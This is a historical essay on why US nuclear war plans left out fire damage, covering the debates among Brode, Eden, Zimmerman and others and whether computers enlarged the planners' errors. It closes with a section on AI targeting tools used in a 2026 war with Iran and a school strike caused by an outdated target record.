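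When all nine factors moved from cautious to generous, the distance at which half the buildings burned doubled. With more extreme values it varied by a factor of five. Brode and Small got these ranges by moving every factor in the same direction at once. If the nine were independent, and each had about a 16 percent chance of being at least as unfavorable to fire as its cautious value, the chance of all nine being that unfavorable together would be about one in 16 million. Some factors are surely linked, since cloud and poor visibility tend to come together, so the true probability is much higher. Even so, the ranges overstated the uncertainty about any one attack, if the individual estimates were sound, and a planner could easily read them as proof that nobody could predict fire. Brode and Small admitted that every estimate still needed research to confirm it.

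Their main report, *Fire Damage and Strategic Targeting* (Brode and Small, 1983), made the case to planners for including fire damage. Brode and Small wrote that planners treated fire as a "bonus effect" because they thought it too uncertain to predict. They answered that an explosion would start so many fires at once that a large fire was assured, and that fire predictions could be "as reliable as corresponding blast damage predictions". They also thought the method could fit the vulnerability-number system that planners already used. They did not ask for a change in the country's aims, but argued that if the guidance called for moderate damage to steel-framed buildings in a large city, fire would achieve it more completely.

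According to Burr, a 1990 study for the agency, probably Brode's *Predictions of Fire Damage From Nuclear Attack on Urban Targets* (1990), put the radius of fire damage at two to five times that of blast, or 4 to 25 times the area. Eden gave a much lower figure, a "very conservative estimate" that fire doubles the damage.

### "Fire is gravy"

By the early 1990s fire predictions were close to becoming part of the war plan, according to a summary of Eden's book from Harvard's Belfer Center. Vice Admiral Michael Colley, the deputy director of the planning staff in Omaha, then ended the research, a decision Eden dates to 1992. Colley thought that fire was unpredictable and that a vulnerability number combining fire and blast was unnecessary. "To my mind, fire is gravy," he said. It made everything worse for the enemy, and he saw no particular need to measure it because "it's just there".

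His two reasons are hard to reconcile. If fire always occurs, planners can count at least some minimum amount of it, but if nobody can tell whether it will occur, it is not a reliable bonus. His view still made sense for an officer whose job was to guarantee a certain level of damage with a large stock of weapons. Blast alone met the requirement, and any fire did no harm to the plan. This reasoning leaves out the cost of the extra weapons and the people the fire would kill, neither of which was part of the damage calculation.

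The records of the decision were still classified when Burr wrote in 2004, so the public account depends on Eden's research. In *Response to My Critics* (Eden 2006), she reported that she had found no evidence that the decision reflected the wishes of the first Bush administration. She argued that presidents' directives left the military a great deal of freedom over how to calculate damage. She had found no particular sensitivity about fire among officers, so she also rejected the idea that they avoided the subject out of horror or fear of public disgust.

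Brode's team finished its work anyway. A report whose number dates it to about 1994 expressed a target's vulnerability to fire in the same kind of code that planners used for blast. It included 288 worked examples and a FORTRAN program, so the planners had software that could have calculated fire damage.

Frankel, Scouras and Ullrich (2015) write in *The Physical Consequences of Nuclear Weapons Use* that the attempts to build a fire prediction tool for military planners "were all judged failures", but they don't say who judged them or by what test. Michael Frankel knew the work firsthand, having monitored Brode and Small's research for the Defense Nuclear Agency. The three also point out that the weapons community had a reason to want fire in the calculation, because each weapon would then count as more effective. That incentive would have been stronger if the planners had been short of weapons.

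Frankel and his colleagues accept that analysts could make a "statistically meaningful estimation" of fire damage for a broad assessment. They doubt only that anyone could predict what would happen to a particular target. But damage expectancy has the same limit, because it is also a statistical measure.

A better defence of the planners is that errors about fire may not cancel out across targets. If the estimate for one factory is too high because of an odd roof, the estimate for the next may be too low. But if the theory overstates fire, or if a week of rain covers half of Russia, the estimates will be too high for hundreds of targets at once.

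### Spread or simultaneous burning

The scientific argument was mainly about how to model a burning city. Those who thought fire was unpredictable used what Eden calls percolation models, in which fire spreads from building to building the way water seeps through porous rock. Brode and Theodore Postol, a physicist who had advised the Navy on nuclear weapons, considered a whole region burning at once and how the heat would affect the air above it.

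In a hypothetical row of buildings, if a single fire starts at one end and has a 0.5 chance of crossing each gap, its chance of reaching the tenth building is 0.5⁹, or about 0.2 percent. If the chance per gap is 0.9, it is 39 percent. An error of that size in the chance per gap changes the answer by a factor of nearly 200, so an engineer who starts from a single fire would have good reason to call fire unpredictable.

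If the heat pulse now sets fire to half the buildings at random, the others can still catch fire from a neighbour on either side. Counting only spread from next door, about 72 percent of the row burns when fire has a 0.5 chance of crossing each gap, and about 85 percent when the chance is 0.9. The same error about gaps now matters far less, because fire does not have to travel far.

The illustration leaves out the inward winds, which Brode and Postol thought decisive. It also assumes that a nuclear explosion would reliably ignite half the buildings, which the other side doubted. In the outer part of the fire zone, where the heat pulse starts few fires, predictions would again depend on how the fires spread.

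Eden found Brode and Postol convincing. She wrote that they reasoned from simple physics, that their results agreed with the historical fires, and that Postol had explained why their opponents' models worked at too small a scale. She concluded that for larger weapons near cities, fire would reach farther than blast in most weather, including most rain, fog and snow, and that analysts could predict fire damage about as well as blast damage. The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson objected that she had taken sides in an open argument. He also worried that Brode's team had borrowed a computer code for fluid flow and used adjustable "knobs" to stretch it to conditions nobody had tested. Eden replied that, from what she could learn, scientists who study weapons effects rely on such adjustments less than weapons designers do. She admitted that physical evidence might still show Brode and Postol to be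 wrong.

### Zimmerman's review

The physicist Peter Zimmerman, of King's College London, made the sharpest public attack on Eden's book in *Physics Today* in April 2005. He wrote that she had exaggerated the importance of fire by assuming that a 100-kiloton bomb exploded at ground level, a height no skilled planner would choose unless he wanted a crater or ground shock. A higher explosion flattens a wider area because the shock wave reflected from the ground reinforces the original one. Zimmerman also wrote that blast had destroyed a far larger area than fire at Hiroshima, and that no reliable way to calculate mass fires had existed until the 1980s.

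He had the example wrong, as Eden pointed out in her reply that July. She had described a 300-kiloton bomb at 1,500 feet. Brode defended that height, which would put about 140 pounds per square inch of pressure on the Pentagon and its underground levels. He agreed that a higher burst might do more damage to the rest of the city.

Zimmerman's point about height still has some merit. By Brode and Small's own calculations, raising a 300-kiloton explosion from about 1,300 feet to 4,700 changes the reach of fire by less than 5 percent. The same change would extend the area of moderate blast damage, so the gap between fire and blast in Eden's example would shrink if the planner wanted to destroy ordinary buildings instead of one very strong one. The gap is so large, though, that it would probably not close.

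Sources disagree about the areas damaged at Hiroshima. The Strategic Bombing Survey's figures support Zimmerman, but Frankel and colleagues write that the fire damage extended well beyond the region of damaging blast. Either way, the Hiroshima bomb's yield was only about 15 kilotons, a twentieth of that in Eden's example. Zimmerman wrote that weapons above roughly 100 kilotons are "primarily useful for their incendiary effect", and that the physicist Hans Bethe had pointed this out in 1950. He thus conceded most of Eden's physical claim for the large weapons that filled American war plans. He and Eden mainly disagreed about why planners had left fire out.

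Zimmerman blamed ordinary government inertia, with poorly paid people working in secret and under pressure. He accused Eden of alleging a conspiracy. She denied it, saying she had argued vigorously against that explanation. Zimmerman was right that nobody in the 1950s had a trustworthy method for predicting fire damage. But Brode, who had helped build the blast method, agreed with Eden that planning might have gone differently if fire had received as much effort as blast from the start.

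### Two weapons instead of three

In the earlier example, each weapon has a 0.8 chance of arriving, and a planner who counts only blast needs three weapons to meet a 90 percent requirement. Two are enough if counting fire raises the chance of damage on arrival from 0.75 to 0.95.

Fire doesn't have to be nearly certain to make this difference. The number of weapons changes at one point, when the chance of damage passes about 0.855:

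| Chance of damage if a weapon arrives | Damage expectancy with two weapons | Weapons needed for 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 (blast only) | 0.840 | 3 |
| 0.85 | 0.898 | 3 |
| 0.86 | 0.903 | 2 |
| 0.95 (blast and fire) | 0.942 | 2 |

The same calculation can include weather. If the chance of damage is 0.95 on a dry day and 0.75 on a wet day, when fire adds nothing, two weapons give a chance of 0.942 on dry days and 0.840 on wet ones. The average reaches 0.90 if about 59 percent of days are dry. A planner who knew the local climate could have counted fire damage without knowing the weather on the day of the war.

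A planner who counted on fire and assigned two weapons to each target instead of three would have been taking a risk. Against a thousand targets, two weapons each would destroy about 942 if the fires occurred and 840 if they didn't, while three weapons each would destroy about 936 without fire. The planner would have saved a thousand weapons but, if the fires didn't occur, left about a hundred more targets standing. That might have been too many if the targets were missile silos, but silos don't burn, so counting fire would not have changed the number of weapons assigned to them. The risk looks much more acceptable for factories, which could not launch weapons.

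These figures are illustrative, and nobody outside the government can say how many weapons the real plan would have saved by counting fire. Eden concluded, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, that ignoring fire let planners demand a far larger arsenal than they needed. Frankel and his colleagues, who are otherwise sceptical, write more cautiously that assessments that counted fire and other omitted effects "might support lower arsenal levels". It is less certain that a smaller requirement would have produced a smaller arsenal, since the staff had a long record of finding targets for whatever weapons it was given.

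### The deaths left out

Leaving out fire damage made nuclear war look less deadly, as well as making weapons look weaker. In September 1985 Postol told a symposium of the Institute of Medicine that one-megaton bombs on 100 American cities would kill 36 to 56 million people, according to the Los Angeles Times' *'Superfires' After Nuclear Attack Could Double Toll*. Standard government studies projected 15 million. He expected the fires, which he called superfires, to kill everyone within six to eight miles of the explosion. His paper, *Possible Fatalities from Superfires Following Nuclear Attacks in or Near Urban Areas* (Postol, 1986), is in the symposium's proceedings.

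Postol's death estimate depends on a fire forming over each city and almost nobody escaping in time. Even if fires formed over only half the cities, and deaths in the others matched the government's figure, the total would still be about 26 to 36 million.

Counting fire would therefore have lowered the official number of weapons needed per target and raised the number of deaths per weapon. It would probably not have changed the number of people killed in a city very much, because the first weapon to arrive would already have set it alight. It would have made a larger difference in attacks that were supposed to spare cities. For a 300-kiloton weapon aimed at an airfield three miles from a suburb, a blast calculation shows most of the houses damaged but standing. If Eden is right, the whole suburb burns. A President choosing between a limited attack and a larger one would have been relying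 on a difference that fire might erase.

Planners did not see such deaths as part of their task. Eden (2020), in *U.S. Planning for Pandemics and Large-Scale Nuclear War*, describes their calculation as a search for the most efficient way to reach the damage goals. In the planners' phrase, civilians are "not objective to" the plan. She also describes a briefing at which someone asked how many people the attack would kill. The officer answered that they were discussing attacks on military targets and went on to the next slide.

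The military did become more concerned about unintended damage during the 1990s, and Burr found signs that the Pentagon took more interest in mass fire late in the decade. In 2000 Brode wrote a guide to nuclear fire for the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, the successor to his old sponsor. He reviewed fire damage at a workshop in Albuquerque in September 2004 and afterwards wrote a paper about it, subtitled "You Can't Get There from Here".

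### Fire models today

Most new work on nuclear fires comes from climate researchers, who want to know how much smoke the fires would send into the upper atmosphere, where it could block sunlight for years. The National Academies reviewed this research in 2025 and found that many studies assume every explosion will start a mass fire, which it called "unlikely", whereas the war planners had assumed that none would. Each assumption suited the people who used it, since climate researchers want to know the worst case and planners want damage they can be sure of.

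The 2025 study is also the most serious recent challenge to Eden's example. It repeats the conditions for a firestorm that researchers drew up in the 1960s: about 40 kilograms or more of combustible material per square metre, half the buildings on fire at once, wind below 3.6 metres per second (about 8 miles an hour), and a burning area of at least 1.3 square kilometres (half a square mile). Estimates for American cities average only 14 to 21 kilograms per square metre. In one inventory that counted open space as well as buildings, residential land had 13 kilograms, commercial land 24 and industrial land 44. By the 40-kilogram test, factory districts could sustain a firestorm, but most of Washington could not.

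The test rests on weak evidence. The 40-kilogram minimum comes from Hiroshima, which had an estimated 39, the lowest fuel load of any city known to have had a firestorm. A handful of cases can't show that firestorms don't form at lower loads. The wartime firestorms also covered only 1.5 to 8 square miles, while a modern weapon might ignite 40 or more, and a larger burning area heats far more air. In *The Large Urban Fire Environment*, Larson and Small calculated the effects of a megaton explosion on three model cities and predicted high-speed winds in all of them. But they belonged to Brode's own group, and nobody has been able to test their calculation at full scale.

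The distinction between a firestorm and a conflagration may matter less to a war planner than to a climate researcher. A conflagration can destroy a factory as thoroughly as a firestorm, and the National Academies say that conflagrations form more easily.

Computers can now simulate burning cities in far more detail than Brode could, including winds, terrain and individual types of fuel. The National Academies cite two such programs, HIGRAD-FIRETEC and a version of a weather forecasting model that includes fire. In a study of a war between India and Pakistan, Jon Reisner and colleagues used HIGRAD-FIRETEC to compare a city left standing with one that the blast had reduced to rubble. The standing city burned much more fiercely, because rubble buries fuel. The blast therefore partly hinders the fire, an effect that the simple doubling rule of 1983 left out.

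Better programs have not removed the main uncertainties. The National Academies report that models of how fire spreads often predict real fires poorly, particularly in cities, because researchers lack data on what the cities contain. They also say it is still unclear whether heat or blast would start more of the fires, and how much modern fire-resistant construction would help. Brode and Small listed nearly the same questions for further research in 1983. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted to set up an independent 21-member scientific panel on the effects of nuclear war, which is due to report in 2027.

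No public document shows that the United States counts fire when it assigns nuclear weapons. Eden wrote in 2006 that those who wanted to include it had lost, and that this had not changed. Frankel and his colleagues wrote in 2015 that fire had never been part of the damage expectancy calculation. Eden's 2020 account still describes targets by how well their materials and structures resist particular weapons effects. The current method is secret, so planners may have changed it since without the public knowing.

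## What historians say the computers contributed

Since the early 1980s historians have tried to explain why American nuclear war plans were so large and why they left out fire damage. They have written mostly about officers, budgets and doctrine, and very little about computers. Most of these historians were studying other questions, so the omission does not prove that computers had no effect. But if an explanation works just as well when clerks with slide rules replace the computers, the computers were probably not the cause.

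### How a frame holds

Lynn Eden has given the most detailed explanation of the missing fire damage. The historian of technology Thomas Hughes (2006), in *Comments on Lynn Eden's Whole World on Fire*, quotes her definition of an organizational frame, which determines what counts as a problem, how people represent it, which strategies they use and what limits a solution must respect. Eden adapted the idea from Wiebe Bijker, who had used it to describe communities of scientists and engineers.

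She starts with an organization's history and goals, which determine the specialists it recruits. The specialists then turn what they know into "knowledge-laden organizational routines", procedures that others can follow without repeating the research. The Air Force recruited structural engineers because of its doctrine of precision bombing, and their work led to the vulnerability number. A planner could look up the hardness of a steelworks without learning that the figure left out fire damage.

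The routine also shaped what people noticed. In a review of the book, Cunningham (2005) repeats Theodore Postol's remark that after the nuclear tests, everything had burned down and the testers were worrying about a nail.

According to CISAC, experts outside the military reinforced the imbalance rather than correcting it. Spinardi (2005), reviewing the book in the journal *Isis*, writes that researchers in the one significant early study of fire failed to distinguish between fires that spread from one or a few starting points and mass fires, which start in many places at nearly the same time. They found no way to predict fire damage, and planners went on treating fire as unpredictable.

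In another review, Bakich points out that organizations find it especially hard to change when the harm from not changing is small or slow to appear. Nobody ever fought the war, so the planners never learned from an actual attack that they had assigned too many weapons.

None of this requires a computer. The most direct mention of calculation is in *Underestimating the Consequences of Use of Nuclear Weapons*, an abstract on the website of Eden's research centre at Stanford. It ends with the point that physicists' understanding is not enough, and that knowledge has to enter "the algorithms used in strategic nuclear war planning". But an algorithm is only a fixed procedure, and analysts in the 1950s carried theirs out with graphs and tables. Missing software also doesn't explain why planners later left out fire damage. By about 1994 Harold Brode's team had written a program to calculate it,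 but no public document shows that the planners used the program.

Spinardi thought it was easy to see why organizations resist change but harder to explain why they sometimes do change. The target reviews of the 1980s suggest part of an answer, since they succeeded once outsiders had the data and the support of a Secretary of Defense. The physicists who studied fire had money from a Pentagon agency, but there is no record that anyone of that rank backed them.

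### Conspiracy, horror and momentum

The physicist Peter Zimmerman accused Eden of alleging a government conspiracy to hide the effects of fire, so that nuclear war would seem less horrible and the armed forces could buy many more weapons. John G. Lewis objected in a letter to *Physics Today* that Zimmerman had condemned the book's real message, about organizational dysfunction, because he disliked its supposed attack on the nuclear establishment. By then Zimmerman had conceded that "perhaps" he should not have written of a conspiracy. Eden replied that conspiracy was not a theme of her book. She had written about professionals who concentrate on certain problems and so become less able to see others.

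Zimmerman's explanation combined inertia, secrecy and pressure, and is close to hers. He added that until the 1970s "every round was precious", so planners had to use each weapon as effectively as possible. But that would have given them a strong reason to count every kind of damage a weapon could do. The claim also fits poorly with the size of the stockpile, which had passed 12,000 weapons by 1959.

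The best evidence of deliberate suppression is a 1957 letter in which Captain Morse said that someone had destroyed a Pentagon study of "bonus" damage. Even if Morse was right, the destruction of one study cannot explain why the planners still counted only blast in 1992, when Vice Admiral Colley openly gave his reasons.

Hughes wrote that officials may have found fire too horrible to contemplate, or may have feared that citizens who knew about it would oppose the build-up of nuclear weapons. He quoted Eden's statement that planners after the war "did not want to think of nuclear weapons as incendiary weapons". He also reported finding no mention of mass fire in a biography of the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn, who was known for facing the realities of nuclear war directly.

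A gap in someone else's biography is weak evidence of what Kahn felt. In 1952, analysts at RAND, where Kahn worked, wrote openly about deaths by fire. Hughes recalls that General Curtis LeMay, who had led the fire raids on Japan, spoke casually about targets his crews had "roasted". Eden had already rejected both motives, but she allowed that a study of high-ranking Air Force officers might find more evidence of them than she had found at lower levels.

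Hughes also proposed replacing Eden's several concepts with one, organizational momentum. He borrowed the idea from physics, where a heavy moving body is hard to stop or turn. In his analogy, an organization's mass includes its physical plant, its employees' skills and its bureaucratic routines. Its direction comes from past choices and its speed from growth. Eden replied that both were trying to explain much the same thing with slightly different materials.

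The difference matters somewhat for the question of computers. Hughes does not discuss them in his comments, but machines, tapes and trained programmers clearly belong to what he calls mass. The Air Force's target file offers a little evidence that they made the organization harder to redirect. Many requests for machine runs had to wait for a programmer, so an analyst with a familiar question got an answer sooner than one with a new question, which favoured old habits. But the most damaging question about the later plans was how many weapons would land around Moscow, and someone in authority could have had it answered without a new program.

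### Presidents and physics

The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson thought Eden had paid too little attention to the politics of presidential administrations. She answered that presidents' directives had not closely guided the details of damage calculations, and invited other scholars to test this by tracing nuclear policy from the White House down to those details.

Later work gives each of them some support. William Burr found that the planners in Omaha worked without reference to Carter's and Reagan's guidance, as Eden would expect. But the planners' autonomy was partly a political decision, because Truman and Eisenhower had chosen to leave most planning to the military. Later politicians could reverse that decision, and the plan did change once Secretary of Defense Caspar Weinberger supported a review.

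Gusterson also complained that Eden had taken sides on the physics. Many sociologists of science follow David Bloor's rule that the same kinds of cause should explain both true and false beliefs, so they may not write that a theory won because it was right. Gusterson thought Eden had in effect written two books. In one she examined an uncertain field of knowledge even-handedly, and in the other she asked why organizations had rejected good science.

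Eden originally intended to stay neutral. She grew uneasy because Brode and Postol had convinced her, and because a book that only reported how each side saw the world seemed to lack a point. The political scientist David Dessler then told her that people can go on arguing about a question that science has settled. He also thought that taking a position would give her a better puzzle to explain. She answered Gusterson that she never used the truth of the fire theory to explain what happened, and could not have, because the people she thought were right had lost. Another critic, Renee Anspach, praised her for taking a stand on a matter with such consequences for society.

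The dispute over whether fire damage could be predicted limits what anyone can blame on the computers. If nobody could have predicted it usefully, leaving it out was a reasonable simplification, not an error for the computers to enlarge. The physics is not settled enough to rule this out for every kind of city. Other faults in the plans do not depend on the dispute, such as the use of nine weapons on three neighbouring targets in Moscow, which was too many whether or not the city would have burned.

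### Rivalry, money and doctrine

The earliest detailed accounts of the first SIOP were more about power than about knowledge. In the summer of 1981 the Navy opened Admiral Burke's papers on the plan, and two doctoral students, David Alan Rosenberg and Fred Kaplan, read them. The archive restricted copying so tightly that they had to rely on notes. According to Burr, the Navy soon closed the files and did not reopen any of them until 1996. Until then, other historians could not check what the two had read.

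In Burr's summary of Rosenberg's 1983 article "The Origins of Overkill," SAC's growing power and independence gave the Air Force a decisive advantage over the other services. Intelligence estimates encouraged the Air Force to ask for weapons to strike an ever longer list of targets. Eisenhower shared the Army's and Navy's concerns but could not change the course of events.

Kaplan's *The Wizards of Armageddon*, published the same year, follows the RAND strategists who wanted to impose "rational order" on nuclear policy and had a difficult time with the military. RAND's analysts did the most calculation, yet they had argued in 1952 that a few dozen very large bombs would be enough. This suggests that calculation by itself did not make plans grow.

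The services were competing for a great deal of money. Eisenhower relied on nuclear weapons to avoid paying for large conventional forces, and this policy favoured the Air Force. Its annual budget authority rose from $11.5 billion in 1954 to $18.6 billion in 1960, according to the Cato Institute (2013).

Wyrick (2016), in *The Evolution of Air and Nuclear Doctrine*, adds belief to power and money as an explanation for SIOP-62. Wyrick, an Air Force officer who had served with nuclear missiles, traces the plan to the theory of strategic bombing that instructors at the Air Corps Tactical School developed from 1920 onward. He argues that SAC's isolation protected this doctrine from criticism, while LeMay punished breaches of regulations strictly and rewarded loyalty very generously. Political leaders thought the resulting plan was out of touch with their aims. Wyrick does not include computers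 in his summary of the causes.

The prewar doctrine, however, called for destroying a few vital industries, while SIOP-62 had 1,060 aim points. Belief in strategic bombing can help explain why officers planned a huge attack on the enemy's homeland, but other factors are needed to explain the length of the list, such as the growth in weapons, the new priority on airfields and a file that already gave codes to thousands of installations.

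Rivalry between the services may better explain why SAC kept counting only blast than why the Air Force started doing so. In 1961 the Army and the Navy asked for fire to be included, and both stood to gain from a smaller SAC plan. George Kistiakowsky, Eisenhower's science adviser, raised the same objection but had no such stake. But the first blast methods date from 1947 and 1948, when the United States had few bombs and SAC had no large arsenal to justify.

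SAC's computers were among Secretary Gates's reasons for putting the joint planning staff in Omaha, where it adopted SAC's methods. The computers may therefore have influenced the plan most through their effect on where the staff worked, before anyone had calculated anything for it. How much they mattered is hard to judge, because SAC also had the planning experience and most of the strategic weapons, and might well have been given the job without them.

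### A solution looking for a problem

A military service may also want computers for reasons that have little to do with the answers they give. Volmar (2019), in *The Computer in the Garbage Can*, argues this about SAGE (Semiautomatic Ground Environment), the 1950s air defence network in which radar stations sent data to large computers that helped operators track and intercept enemy bombers. Earlier histories tended to treat SAGE as a rational response to the Soviet bomber threat. Volmar instead uses what sociologists call the garbage-can model, in which problems and solutions can arise independently in a large organization and join unpredictably.

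The history of SAGE fits this model fairly well. The schedule of December 1955 called for 46 direction centres at a total cost of $1.161 billion. Each would have two computers, one of them a spare, and each computer took up 21,000 square feet. The Air Force built 22 centres, and by 1962 the program was costing $2 billion a year. It began closing centres before it had opened the last one. SAGE was meant to stop mass bomber raids, but these never became a real threat because the Soviet Union had put its money into missiles, which SAGE could not defend against.

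Historians have nonetheless judged SAGE a success in other ways. Hughes, in an earlier book, treated it as a great school for engineers and managers and the source of methods for later computer systems. Volmar answers that nobody could have predicted those benefits when the Air Force took up the project, so they cannot explain why it did. Paul Edwards, whom Volmar also quotes, thought SAGE would have failed in war but "worked as ideology" because it gave people an impression of active defence.

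Volmar concludes that the Air Force ended up with separate systems that each looked reasonable to their users but together offered little against a global nuclear war. The Moscow targets show the same pattern, with three records that were each sensible adding up to at least nine weapons. The ground rules for SIOP-62 also seem to have started with the weapons and then looked for a need, since the staff had to find a use for every available weapon.

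The comparison works less well for the software in Omaha. The staff there had specific problems, such as finding bombers that would arrive over neighbouring targets at dangerous moments, and their programs solved some of them. Volmar's case is still a good reason not to treat the purchase of a computer as evidence that an organization was planning more rationally, or to assume that the computer led the planners astray.

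### Testing the charge against the computers

Critics have blamed other military technology in a similar way. Frank Barnaby, a former director of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, thought that more precise weapons had pushed the superpowers from deterrence towards plans for fighting a nuclear war. "The military technological tail wags the political dog," he wrote. MacKenzie, in *Nuclear War Planning and Strategies of Nuclear Coercion*, identified this as technological determinism, the belief that machines drive policy. A historian who wants to avoid the same mistake with computers has to show what the computers changed while the doctrine, the weapons and the orders stayed the same.

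A computer could have enlarged the planners' errors by adding more unnecessary weapons per target, or by letting the staff make the same error on more targets. Suppose a rule adds one unnecessary weapon to each target, and the staff can plan for 400 targets by hand or 1,000 by computer. The error per target is the same, but the computer plan wastes 1,000 weapons instead of 400.

There is little sign that the computers increased the error per target. Before the joint staff existed, the Air Force had already chosen to calculate damage from blast, and analysts were doing so by hand. The 1948 plan already assigned nearly two bombs to each city, and the damage requirements that later called for three or more weapons came from officers and officials. In 1960 Kistiakowsky found that the staff had replaced some of the machine's results with its own judgment, so people made the final decisions on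 at least part of the plan.

The case is stronger for the number of targets. SAC's 1956 rule, which put nearly every installation with the right code on the list, depended on a file that only machines could search quickly. By 1962 a computer was also checking the timing of thousands of sorties, which would have taken people far longer. Without that check, an attack with more than 3,000 weapons might have been too dangerous for the crews flying it.

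But planners still chose the weapons and routes for SIOP-63 by hand, and the plan was large anyway. In the 1950s the separate commands had no common timing check, yet they planned very large attacks, which overlapped badly. The computers probably did more to make a large plan workable than to make the planners want one.

Another argument for the charge is that a shared method can greatly enlarge an error. If planners working separately make random mistakes on 1,000 targets, assigning one weapon too many as often as one too few, most of the mistakes cancel and the total is typically off by about 32 weapons, the square root of 1,000. If they all use the same faulty table and assign one too many every time, the total is off by 1,000. But the shared method in this case was a system of vulnerability numbers, which worked the same way on paper. It was also easier to correct than separate judgments,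 because fixing one table would have corrected every target at once.

Calculation may also have made the plan harder to challenge. Hughes thought people with scientific training tend to prefer whatever looks objective and quantitative, which would have favoured blast calculations over the messier evidence from burned cities. Eden describes briefings on the war plan as rapid series of slides, with far more information than anyone could absorb and little time for questions. The results appeared as percentages of targets destroyed, and everyone understood that the basic premises were not open to discussion.

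There is little written evidence that numbers persuaded the people who mattered. Kistiakowsky and Burke both doubted the calculations behind SIOP-62 and accepted the plan for other reasons. The clearest case of arithmetic protecting the planners is Glenn Kent's defence of the warheads aimed at the Tallinn sites, and anyone could repeat that calculation by hand. General Power had the records of his staff's war games destroyed, which shielded the results from critics better than computer output could have.

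Some kinds of evidence would help decide whether the computers enlarged the error or only accompanied it:

| Evidence | The computers enlarged the error if | They only accompanied it if | What the public record offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A staff with SAC's doctrine, weapons and orders but no computers | Its plan was much smaller | Its plan was about as large | No known example |
| Machine results from 1960 beside the final plan | The machine called for more weapons than the officers would have chosen | The officers added weapons to the machine's total | Kistiakowsky's finding that the staff set some results aside; censors removed the details |
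| Weapons per aim point before and after a step moved to a machine | The ratio jumped, with the requirements unchanged | The ratio stayed the same or followed the requirements | About 1.9 bombs per city in 1948 and 3.1 weapons per aim point in 1961, under different requirements; later counts of aim points are secret |
| Papers of officials who dropped their objections | They cited the calculations | They cited time, pressure or the lack of an alternative | Burke cited pressure and the value of a common plan |

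SAC's two target lists of 1956 are a partial experiment, since SAC made them with the same tools under different orders. A limit on nuclear material cut the list by nearly two-thirds. To learn what the computers added, a historian would need to compare lists made with different tools under the same orders.

Comparing British and American planning wouldn't easily isolate the effect of the computers, because the two air forces began with different doctrines. According to Spinardi, the British preferred blanket bombing, which suited night raids, and quickly saw the value of incendiary bombs for burning cities. If British nuclear planners later produced smaller plans with fewer machines, the cause might have been the doctrine or the machines. The British case would be a better test of Eden's theory that the American doctrine of precision bombing led planners to count blast and leave out fire.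 An air force with long experience of burning cities should have been more likely to count fire, so if the British also counted only blast, the American doctrine can't be the whole explanation.

Gusterson had wanted such comparisons in Eden's book, and Eden agreed that they were perhaps the most important way to extend her research. She had asked historians about British planning but had not searched the archives. She had also questioned a few retired Russian generals, and once thought she had a clear answer about how Soviet planners treated fire, but it became murky when she asked for more detail. Until someone establishes what the British and Soviet planners counted and what tools they used, neither case can show what an American plan would have looked like without computers.

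## AI tools in military planning and the lesson drawn from the case, 2022–2026

In 1960 the machines in Omaha sorted cards, held the target list and helped group aim points. Newer software does more. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that American officers used a program to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons for them in the war with Iran that began in February 2026. Several writers have since argued that such tools enlarge an organization's mistakes, much as critics have suspected the Omaha computers of doing.

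### The argument in steps

The argument is about a faithful tool, an instrument that does what its users ask within the terms in which they ask it. It runs as follows:

1. An organization gives the tool a goal, a measure of success and a body of records.
2. All three reflect the organization's habits, so they contain mistakes and leave things out.
3. The tool works within those terms. It can prevent slips in carrying out the task, but not errors in the task itself.
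4. Because the tool makes the work faster and cheaper, the organization applies the same terms to many more cases and spends less time on each.
5. The results look precise or read well, so people question them less.
6. A more obedient tool therefore does nothing to reduce this kind of harm, and may increase it.

None of this requires the tool to malfunction or to pursue aims of its own. The first two steps are hard to dispute. The third held for the computers in Omaha but may not hold for a language model, which can comment on the task. The fourth and fifth are claims about how people behave. There is little evidence for the fifth from 1960, since the officials who left the fullest records doubted the machine calculations.

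Rebecca Crootof, a law professor, made a version of the argument in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (April 2026), writing that bad data fed into target selection gives bad results and that AI produces them "at unprecedented speed and scale". Just Security's legal analysis *When Intelligence Fails* (2026) similarly warns that systems trained on historical data can repeat historical errors.

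*Kill Chain* (2026), an essay in the newsletter Artificial Bureaucracy, states the lesson most fully and supports it with examples from earlier wars. In Vietnam, the Air Force scattered 20,000 sensors along the Ho Chi Minh Trail and sent aircraft where its computers predicted trucks would be. It claimed to have destroyed or damaged 46,000 trucks. The CIA reported that the claims for one year exceeded the number of trucks believed to exist in all of North Vietnam. Before the 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, each review of the target relied on the one before, so a single wrong location seemed to have passed many checks.

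Nobody seems to have used the SIOP, or Lynn Eden's research on fire damage, as evidence for this argument about AI. Policy writing often compares AI with nuclear weapons, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) has "Lessons from the Nuclear Age" in its subtitle. But applying the lesson of the planners' blast tables to today's software is an inference, and its strength depends on how alike the two are.

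### Targets in Iran

The clearest recent test comes from conventional bombing. The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 so that computers could search drone video that analysts had no time to watch. Palantir later built it into the Maven Smart System, which puts satellite images, radar and other intelligence on one screen and lets officers move a target from detection to approval. According to Artificial Bureaucracy, about 2,000 people worked on targeting for the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and 20 soldiers using Maven did the same amount of work in Army exercises. By 2024 the goal was a thousand targeting decisions an hour, which would give each of those soldiers 72 seconds per decision. A Pentagon official said at a conference that more than 100,000 personnel now use the system (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*).

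American forces hit 1,000 targets in Iran in the first 24 hours and more than 2,000 within a week, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). By 11 March the total was 5,500. Accounts differ on how much of the targeting a language model did. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026), a Washington Post report, says that Maven, paired with Anthropic's model Claude, suggested and ranked targets and gave their coordinates. Artificial Bureaucracy says that older image-recognition software finds the targets, while language models only summarize documents and answer queries.

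On the first morning, 28 February, missiles struck a girls' elementary school in the town of Minab and killed at least 165 children, teachers and parents. The Defense Intelligence Agency still listed the building as part of a naval base, although Iran had fenced it off between 2013 and 2016. The agency identifies each place in its target database by a "basic encyclopedia" number, a term taken from the Bombing Encyclopedia.

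An intelligence analyst had noticed the change in 2019 and written a note about it. But the tool that held the note was not linked to the official target database, according to a Los Angeles Times investigation summarized in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. Staff later reviewed the building several times without correcting the record.

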